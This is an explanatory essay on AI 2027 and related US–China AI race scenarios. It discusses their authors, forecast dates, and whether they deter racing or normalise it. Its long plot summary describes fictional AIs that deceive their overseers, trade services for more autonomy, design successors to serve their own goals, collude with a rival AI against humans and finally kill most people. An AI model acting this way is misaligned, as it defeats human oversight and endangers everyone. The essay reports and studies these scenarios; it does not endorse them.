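# US–China AI race scenarios by former lab insiders: do they warn against racing or make it seem inevitable?

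## What are these scenarios and who wrote them?

US–China AI race scenarios are detailed stories, with dates, about how American and Chinese companies might compete to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The best known is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a year earlier. The story has two endings. In one, a Chinese rival is close behind, so the leading American company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, and humanity dies. In the other, the company falls back on a more transparent AI, and people keep control.

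The authors have written that they think the first choice is the worse one. But a vivid account of two countries racing may frighten readers away from racing, and it may also give them the impression that the race is already under way and nobody can stop it, so the sensible thing to do is try to win.

### The ideas behind the stories

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. Companies word the definition differently, and OpenAI's phrase is systems "generally smarter than humans", according to TIME's 2024 profile *Daniel Kokotajlo*. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

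The move from the first to the second could be quick because AI can speed up the making of better AI. AI research is mental work, and a lot of it is programming, which AI already does well. AI Futures Project expresses this speedup as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. The group estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest. Better AI raises the multiplier, which brings still better AI sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast run of it an intelligence explosion.

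In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion takes nine months. An AI that can do the job of the best human programmer arrives in March 2027, one that can do all the mental work of AI research in August, and superintelligence in December. AI can't keep speeding up its own research forever. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after another five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times faster would hit them after 18 to 37 days. The worry is how much AI would advance before then.

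An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. The problem arises because a large neural network's behaviour emerges from training on huge amounts of data rather than being programmed line by line. A company can train an AI to follow a written set of goals and rules, but it has no reliable way to look inside the AI and check whether it has adopted them. In the story, the AI ends up with whatever goals score best in training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can't distinguish honest answers from those that merely look honest outside a narrow range of checkable questions.

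Once AI does the research, a misaligned AI is designing its own successor. Checking an AI for misalignment takes time, and a company racing a rival two months behind has very little time to do it.

### Why a story and not a list of odds

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of a future that its authors consider plausible but not certain. The genre is older than AI, and AI Futures Project compares its work to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan. The group concedes that predicting the arrival of superhuman AI is harder than predicting a third world war, because superhuman AI would be a larger departure from past events.

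It gives two reasons for doing it anyway. People who have to write down what happens in each month must face questions that a general argument lets them skip. Concrete predictions also keep people honest, because everyone can see years later who was right. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, gave a third reason in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He said a scenario reaches a wide audience and "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That reason is about persuasion, and it matters more than the other two for judging how these texts affect their readers.

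Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Lifland accepts this. He and his colleagues tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and filled in the rest with specifics they knew to be improbable. He recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI would end up with the exact goals it has in the story.

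He also pointed out the opposite problem, that a story made only of likely steps comes out too calm. If a wild event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen. A three-year story written that way contains no wild event, although the chance of at least one is about two in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still erred on the side of being too calm.

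The authors wrote the scenario period by period until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the arrival of AGI. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, play opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has already stolen a copy. Because the exercises start from a close race, they can show a good deal about how people behave in one, but nothing about whether one will happen.

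### The authors

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on scenario planning rather than building models. He resigned in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* takes this from his page on the forum LessWrong. He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of the departures written at the time, puts that at 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

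The other four authors of *AI 2027* come from elsewhere:

- Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He had earlier worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant.
- Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and before that did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and had been a fellow at a policy institute.
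- Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He volunteered to rewrite the others' material in an engaging style.

Only one of *AI 2027*'s five authors, Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, though the scenario is commonly described as "written by former OpenAI staff". Lifland credits Kokotajlo, the lead author, with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Dean supplied the forecasts of computing power and security. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the scenario's success, although Alexander spent much less time on it than the others. None of the five biographies mentions expertise on China. Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI lend some authority to the scenes inside an American AI company, but rather less to those in Beijing.

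Leopold Aschenbrenner, the other former insider whose writing shaped this debate, worked on safety research at OpenAI, the technical problem of controlling AI, rather than on governance. He too left in the spring of 2024, but OpenAI dismissed him.

Between them these people produced four texts that come up again and again:

- **August 2021:** *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post in which Kokotajlo told the story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He was not yet at OpenAI.
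- **June 2024:** *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must stay ahead of China.
- **April 2025:** *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean.
- **July 2026:** AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, with the subtitle *Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. It describes a US–China deal that delays superintelligence, and the authors label it a recommendation, not a prediction.

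The first of these explains why anyone paid attention to the third. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and in it he anticipated AI that reasons in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that his colleague "got it all right", and then listed the exceptions. The export controls came in 2022, not 2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda never arrived. That is a good record for one forecast, but it covers a period when AI was still a tool under human control, and most of the drama in *AI 2027* happens after that period.

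### What the authors claimed about dates

The title of *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, not their median, the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of existing. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest trailing off over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030.

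*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, gives the median forecasts at the time *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The story stayed in 2027 because that had been Kokotajlo's median when the work began, and moving everything by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. In the launch post, Alexander advised readers to treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is a fair description.

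| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |

For most of a year after publication, the forecast dates moved later. Several newspapers reported this in January 2026 as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027, but they overstated the shift by comparing the old most-likely year with the new median. The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this reversal to AI becoming good at long programming tasks faster than the group had expected.

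The latest revision, of 10 November 2026, is the sharpest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had looked inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

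Others who follow the same evidence do not go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is no evidence of whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, where data may be slow to collect. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop itself. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to an explosion in which better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, advances progress by many orders of magnitude within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above one half. The year in the title looks much less far-fetched than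 it did in January, but the step from automated research to superintelligence is still a matter of judgement.

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. In the same post, the team calls for such a slowdown, first across the industry and then by international agreement. The team means the forecast to describe what happens if people fail to act, but a reader who overlooks the assumption will take it as a statement of what is going to happen.

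### Two readings of their effect

A race scenario could serve as a warning that makes racing less likely by showing where it leads, or it could normalize the race and make it more likely by teaching readers to take it for granted. These are claims about effects, so the authors' intentions can't settle which is right. AI Futures Project said its goal was predictive accuracy and that it also hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", but a scenario written with that hope may not have that effect.

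If the scenarios do warn against racing, officials who cite *AI 2027* should mention that people lose control of the AI in it, and then favour slower development, inspections or talks with Beijing. Reading the scenarios should make people more willing to accept restraint, but no more convinced that the other country would cheat. People inside AI companies should find it easier to argue for holding back a model they don't trust. Chinese readers should see a danger to both countries.

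If the story instead makes racing seem normal, officials would cite the stolen AI and the two-month lead when asking for more spending, tighter chip controls and faster work. Proposals for a pause would start to sound naive to people who had not thought about them before. Chinese readers would treat the story as a glimpse of American plans and conclude that they need to hurry.

Some evidence that looks relevant fits both possibilities, that the scenarios warn against racing and that they make it seem inevitable. A reader who now expects superintelligence within a few years may want to stop it or to get there first. Tighter security at AI companies is also ambiguous, since it protects a lead but makes a slowdown safer to attempt. Fear is also a poor guide. The most informative readers are those who believe the bad ending, find it terrifying, and then have to decide whether their own side should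 speed up or slow down.

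## What happens in AI 2027, and what does the race with China do in the story?

The characters in *AI 2027* repeatedly have to choose between speeding up and slowing down, and they nearly always speed up. The main exception is an October 2027 committee vote, which favors slowing down in only one of the story's two endings. The story is the same in both until that vote. AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then went back to the vote and wrote the slowdown ending as a more hopeful alternative.

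### How the race starts

AI 2027 begins with a race between companies. It uses fictional ones, such as OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, to avoid singling out real firms. In late 2025, OpenBrain wants to beat both DeepCent and its American competitors, which are three to nine months behind. It plans to do this by building AI that is good at AI research. Early in 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50% faster. A thief would gain nearly the same speed-up, so Agent-1 is worth stealing, and the company's security can't yet keep out a determined government.

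China starts from a weak position. American export controls have cut it off from the best chips, and its own are about three years behind. Together with older and smuggled chips, these give it about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. China's leader, identified only as the General Secretary, prefers factories to software and has avoided a big push into AI. In mid-2026 hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research.

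Over about a year, China's AI companies go from sharing ideas to sharing models and splitting up work between their datacentres, and finally the best researchers merge into a single group under DeepCent. A new secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips. Some Party members already talk of blockading or invading Taiwan, where the best chips come from.

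Pooling chips doesn't make up for weaker models, and China keeps falling behind on algorithms. So its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security, so they decide to wait for a better model rather than steal Agent-1 now.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps the model secret. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do, and so do the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, whose officials are mostly interested in using it for hacking. Someone suggests nationalizing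 OpenBrain, but advisers from the tech industry talk the President out of it. He settles for stricter security rules, but China steals Agent-2 before they can help.

The theft turns a contest between companies into one between governments. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. In May, OpenBrain's staff have to get security clearances, a measure against Chinese spies. In the process, the company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety, some of those most likely to object later, for fear that they might talk to the press.

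### August 2027: a two-month lead

By August, AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and the officials who know about it are as grim as officials were in the worst part of the Cold War. They wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI hacking could leave a rival defenceless. The President also wonders whether the AIs are on America's side, and OpenBrain tells him they are fully obedient.

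In AI 2027, China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power this month, OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent. China's one advantage is that DeepCent uses nearly all of the country's computing power, while America's is divided among competing companies. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs make its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain.

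The shares come from *Compute Forecast*, which Dean (2025) wrote for the project. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and the leading company's share to rise from 5–10 per cent to 15–20 per cent. China's overall share would hardly change, but the country would go from devoting a small part of it to AGI to devoting nearly all of it. Dean labels this part of his forecast "uncertain but informed".

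Many readers thought the story underrated China. In reply, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that computing power matters more than talent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model, even a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best alive, would speed up progress only 25 times, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference. The argument depends heavily on timing. The group agrees that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, when China might be making its own advanced chips. The group also writes that it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. Oddly, given that winning the race kills everyone in the story, it tells readers who care more about the contest that a few hundred million dollars spent on enforcing chip sanctions could "decisively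 win the AI race".

OpenBrain's two-month lead is significant because research is moving so fast. At 25 times normal speed, OpenBrain makes about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. In September the speed-up reaches 50 times, and two months are worth more than eight years, so nobody in the story sees a short pause as a minor concession. But DeepCent is also moving at less than half of OpenBrain's speed, and AI 2027 projects that the gap will grow. When people in the story argue about pausing in September and October, they keep bringing up the two months but never mention the difference in speed.

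The White House believes it must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". It tightens the chip controls again and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It draws up plans to take datacentres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, and it asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue. In that planning, the intelligence agencies worry most that the AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary such as China.

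Diplomats consider a treaty. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear arms control offers a starting point. The two countries could agree, for instance, to halt research if evidence emerged of AIs going rogue. But officials in Washington would rather increase their lead. China is behind and afraid of losing, so it has good reason to want a treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. Even the doves in Beijing want to try again to steal OpenBrain's weights, perhaps by getting into a datacentre in person, and the hawks want to move against Taiwan.

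### The memo and the vote

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned and deceives its overseers. The company's safety researchers notice worrying signs, though no single one is conclusive, and set out their case in an internal memo. They want to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent model, even if the new model is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they keep using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind and a pause could give China the lead, and with it control over the future.

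OpenBrain has never put much effort into checking its models. Only about ten people in the secret part of the project have real experience with aligning superhuman AI. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 3 per cent of its internal research computing power on alignment in 2027 and the other 97 per cent on making its AI more capable.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies answer that there is an arms race, AGI is inevitable and America has to be first. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide what to do about Agent-4.

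The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against them, and that they should stop using it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at nearly full speed.

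In AI 2027, a treaty is less far-fetched than it sounds. China asked for one in August and is publicly calling for a pause while the committee meets. But China also stole Agent-2 eight months before the meeting, and its propaganda accounts are trying to turn Americans against AI. The committee has no good way to tell whether Beijing wants safety or time to catch up.

Both fear of China and self-interest push the committee towards continuing the research. In its summary of the story, AI Futures Project points out that the people making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research down. A member could vote to continue for one of these reasons while citing the other.

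A ten-member committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Humanity survives only in the slowdown ending, so its survival depends on two members changing their votes.

### The race ending

OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals. By November, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It offers to run power plants, develop weapons and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China in exchange for more autonomy. The Oversight Committee, delighted at the chance to beat China, agrees. AI Futures Project writes that the AI uses the race as an "excuse" to get people to deploy it ever more widely, which they wanted to do anyway.

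In the same month China makes its most serious offer. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and the General Secretary realizes that America's AI could soon bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that AI may be misaligned, and he is frightened. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues. AI 2027 puts the last realistic chance for humans to keep control in December 2027, about a month after the President turns down the treaty.

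In 2028 Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the US government. Only DeepCent-2, the new Chinese AI, sees what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. On the AIs' advice, the two governments arm against each other. Both put AI in charge of their defences and set up special economic zones where AI runs the factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

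In 2029 the two countries sign a treaty and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help Americans, Chinese and everyone else flourish but actually pursues the goals of the two old AIs. For a while life is very good, with most diseases cured and poverty ended. By 2030 the robot economy is running out of room, and midway through the year Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, including in America, which had won the race. Drones hunt down the survivors, and the robots go on to settle the solar system.

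### The slowdown ending

The committee decides to slow down because of public anger and its members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who increase its alignment expertise fivefold. They soon establish that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

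The opponents of a slowdown were right that OpenBrain would lose its lead. By December DeepCent has an AI of similar ability, which is about when one would expect it to close a two-month gap.

But only the use of one model has slowed, and the government is racing harder than before. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which is about five times China's share. AI now does all the AI research in both countries, so China can no longer make up for a lack of chips with brilliant people.

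China therefore expects to fall hopelessly behind. In December 2027 it wants both countries to slow down, and it considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss pausing outright, merging the two projects into one international project, and creating an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Both countries have already been working on ways to enforce an agreement. But neither wants to be seen as giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical checks would stop the other from cheating, so they do nothing.

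In January 2028 DeepCent faces the same problem OpenBrain had in October, except that the rival is now America. It suspects that its model is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was, and it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts say they know how to align an AI quickly, and the Party wants to believe them. DeepCent picks a method that everyone in the room thinks will work, but it fails.

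By February OpenBrain is ahead again, with AI that speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40 per cent. OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, gives the President several options. If America holds back, China will overtake it. If America races hard, it may be able to crush China, at some risk of nuclear war. If the two countries make a deal, each can get most of what it wants, and there will be more time to make sure the next AI is safe. The President decides to race hard. AI 2027 calls this strategy "We win, they lose", a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen. The President hopes that China won't go to war, and that if it does, there will still be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

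OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4. The evidence that it is safe looks good, but AIs produced most of it, and the researchers know they won't get a second try. Some beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, so the decision to go ahead, which killed everyone in the other ending, works out well here.

At a summit in June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the weights. The warning is true, but it comes from a government that has spent months trying to defeat China, and China suspects a trick. The Americans then offer tests that the Chinese can run themselves. When the tests find nothing wrong, the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have interfered, and the talks stall.

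In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide the resources of space. Safer-4 gets the larger share because it and America are stronger, and DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do more or less as it likes on Earth. A public peace treaty hides the bargain. The arms build-up slows, and the Vice President, who was far behind in the polls in March, easily wins the November election.

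Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. A bloodless coup follows, then elections, and countries begin to join a world government called the United Nations but plainly under American control. People settle the solar system and prepare to go further. AI 2027 leaves open whether the small committee that controls the AI ever gives up its power.

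### China as the reason not to stop

Across the two endings, people repeatedly have a chance to stop, slow down or keep more control for themselves, and someone cites China as the reason not to.

| Date and branch | The choice | The reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027, before the vote | The White House can seek a treaty or try to extend its lead | America would lose catastrophically to China | It sets out to win, and China's overtures fail |
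| September 2027, before the vote | OpenBrain can shelve Agent-4 | DeepCent is two months behind and could take the lead | Agent-4 stays in use |
| October 2027, the vote | The committee can stop using Agent-4 | A slowdown would give up America's lead | 6–4 to continue in the race ending, 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending |
| November 2027, race ending | The committee can refuse Agent-5 more autonomy | This is the moment to beat China | Agent-5 gets more autonomy |
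| November 2027, race ending | The President can accept a treaty to pause | America is winning | He turns it down |
| 2028, race ending | The US military can keep humans in charge of its weapons | Agent-5 reports terrifying new Chinese weapons | The military hands over more and more to Agent-5 |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Both countries can slow down together | China might cheat, and a deal would look like giving in | They do nothing |
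| February 2028, slowdown ending | The President can make a deal | America can defeat China outright | He chooses "We win, they lose" |
| April 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain can take longer to check Safer-4 | DeepCent is close behind | Work goes on, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned |

The argument that OpenBrain must keep racing because of China fails only once, in the October vote of the slowdown ending. In September the argument is that OpenBrain can't stop because its lead is too small, and in November it is that OpenBrain has no reason to stop because it is winning. If a small lead and a growing lead both count against stopping, no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down for safety. AI 2027 doesn't spell this out, but it is the best argument against racing in the story.

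Readers who favour racing can also find support in AI 2027. In the story, China steals the American model and catches up when OpenBrain slows down. China's AI is misaligned too, so a Chinese victory would have been no safer. America gets through the slowdown because it has five times as much computing power, which is a reason to build datacentres and keep chips away from China.

The race leaves people less time to find the AI's misalignment and makes them less willing to act on it. It doesn't cause the misalignment, since the same training could have gone wrong without DeepCent. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety, and in the story DeepCent does this as much as OpenBrain. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Corin Katzke agreed that the race makes leaders in the story reluctant to pause, though he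 thought deterrence could play a larger role than AI 2027 gives it.

OpenBrain also has rivals at home. In July 2027 the other American companies ask for rules to slow it down, but they fail because the President sides with OpenBrain. Four months later, in the slowdown ending, he shuts down their projects with a law and some concessions. He has no such power over DeepCent. Domestic rivals can also be a reason to hurry, but only China is a reason the US government can't remove by itself.

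### Who asks for a deal, and what the treaties do

In AI 2027, China is usually the side that seeks a deal. It makes overtures in August 2027, joins the call for a pause in October, offers large concessions in November in the race ending, and wants a mutual slowdown in December in the slowdown ending. Washington either declines or lets the matter drop. China is behind for most of this time, so it has an obvious reason to want a pause, which also gives Americans an obvious reason to doubt its motives. But the two countries still can't agree in December 2027, when their AIs are about equally capable. People don't negotiate a slowdown by themselves in either ending.

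They don't think this is because a deal would be impossible to check. In an appendix, AI Futures Project goes through several methods:

- **Spies and satellites** could look for large training runs, but this is the easiest method to evade.
- **Inspectors** could check that both countries have switched off their AI chips. This is the most reliable method and also extremely expensive. Each side would probably hide some chips, but a hidden 5 per cent could do research only about 5 per cent as fast.
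- **Devices attached to the chips** could report what the chips are doing. Both countries would help to design them, and inspectors would look for tampering.
- **AI lie detectors** could test whether officials are telling the truth about breaking the treaty. Politicians would hate them.

In the story, the AIs are confident that devices on the chips would work if both governments let each other take part, so the obstacle in December is political. AI 2027 could have had the two leaders accept such a scheme, but its writers evidently found it more believable that the leaders wouldn't.

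In both endings, the United States and China sign a treaty that their AIs have designed for them. The method is much the same each time. The two AIs build a new AI, Consensus-1, that will always enforce the treaty. The countries then replace their old chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, and they do it in step so that neither gains an advantage. A country that breaks the treaty after replacing 30 per cent of its chips would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own computing power as well as all of its opponent's. Hiding some old chips wouldn't help much, because Consensus-1 will search for them.

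This is a clever way for two governments to make an agreement without trusting each other, but they still have to trust the AIs that design Consensus-1. AI Futures Project acknowledges this in another appendix, where it calls the design impossible today but easy once people know how to align a superintelligence. In the race ending, neither AI is aligned, and Consensus-1 takes on the goals of both. The AIs have betrayed the people in America and China who celebrate the 2029 treaty.

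In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, isn't, so DeepCent-2 betrays China's government in the treaty of July 2028. It tells China's leaders that the peace is fair. Safer-4 fully and accurately explains the secret bargain to the White House, which signs anyway. The public in both countries hears only about the peace treaty and welcomes it. AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or one side's effective surrender. In this ending, China's government believes it has made a deal, but it loses power about two years later.

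## Is the slowdown ending a warning or a reassurance?

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the hopeful one, but its authors have repeatedly told readers not to treat it as a plan. Critics think it misleads people anyway. Some who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence say the ending depends on far too much luck. Others object that only the American AI turns out to be safe, which makes AI safety look like the same thing as beating China.

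### What the authors meant

In its introduction to *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project writes that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In footnote 4, attached to that passage, the group acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. It denies doing this and adds that it hopes the events in the story never happen.

The footnote is a good answer to the suspicion that the authors secretly want a race, but it does little to address the other worry, that a sincere and reluctant forecast could still persuade people that a race is coming.

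In the appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", the authors say they prefer slowing down to racing but "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". They promise quite different recommendations of their own and, in the meantime, refer readers to a TIME op-ed about transparency at AI companies. Their full alternative, the US–China deal in *AI 2040*, came out fifteen months later.

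In another, blunter appendix at the close of the slowdown ending, AI Futures Project describes the ending as its best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, a lot of technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It admits that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard it is to align an AI.

The authors then write that many people seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI. In a footnote, they suggest that most of these people are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, and expect it to go well because they don't think the AI will be misaligned. The authors gathered from private conversations that most people at the leading companies don't expect to have to slow down at all.

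The slowdown ending was partly a challenge to optimists. The authors ask them to write their own ten pages showing how things go well, and AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. If you read the ending as the companies' unstated plan, written out month by month, its lucky breaks are useful because they show how much has to go right. But readers have to open the appendix to learn that the authors consider these breaks lucky.

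### Two endings, two methods

The authors wrote the race ending without aiming for a particular result. For the slowdown ending, they started from the October vote and looked for the path most likely to leave humans in control. They found this harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position, and they went through several versions.

It's like the difference between asking what will probably happen to a very sick patient and asking how she would recover, if she did. An honest answer to the second question will include some lucky events, and it won't show how likely she is to recover. Readers of *AI 2027* see two endings that branch from a single close vote and could easily take them for equally likely outcomes.

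The vote depends on some luck, because OpenBrain's researchers first have to notice that Agent-4 is working against them. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected, in which case there would be no memo to leak and nothing for the committee to vote on. Neither ending covers this possibility, which is worse than the situation both endings start from.

In the story, Agent-4 thinks in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 says that the first AIs to automate AI research might instead still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". By October 2027 in the story, the plot relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs more capable than the people writing it, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

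### What happened in the tabletop exercises

The authors have run more than 30 of the tabletop exercises that helped them write the scenario. AI Futures Project describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, whose past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the scenario that feels to the authors "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. They say the games forced them to be concrete about what an AI or a government would do.

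Most of the games end with someone building superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

This gives the range of outcomes but not how often each one happened. In his April 2025 review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, encouraged Kokotajlo to compile those statistics from his notes.

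The most useful figures would be how often the American and Chinese players agreed to slow down without an AI arranging it, and how often the agreement held. If players regularly made and kept such agreements, the writers chose to leave them out of both endings, but if they almost never did, the omission reflects how the games went, at least for games that begin with a stolen model and a very close race. The word "most" allows for some games that ended without superintelligence, but in those games the players may have stopped it, fought a war or run out of time.

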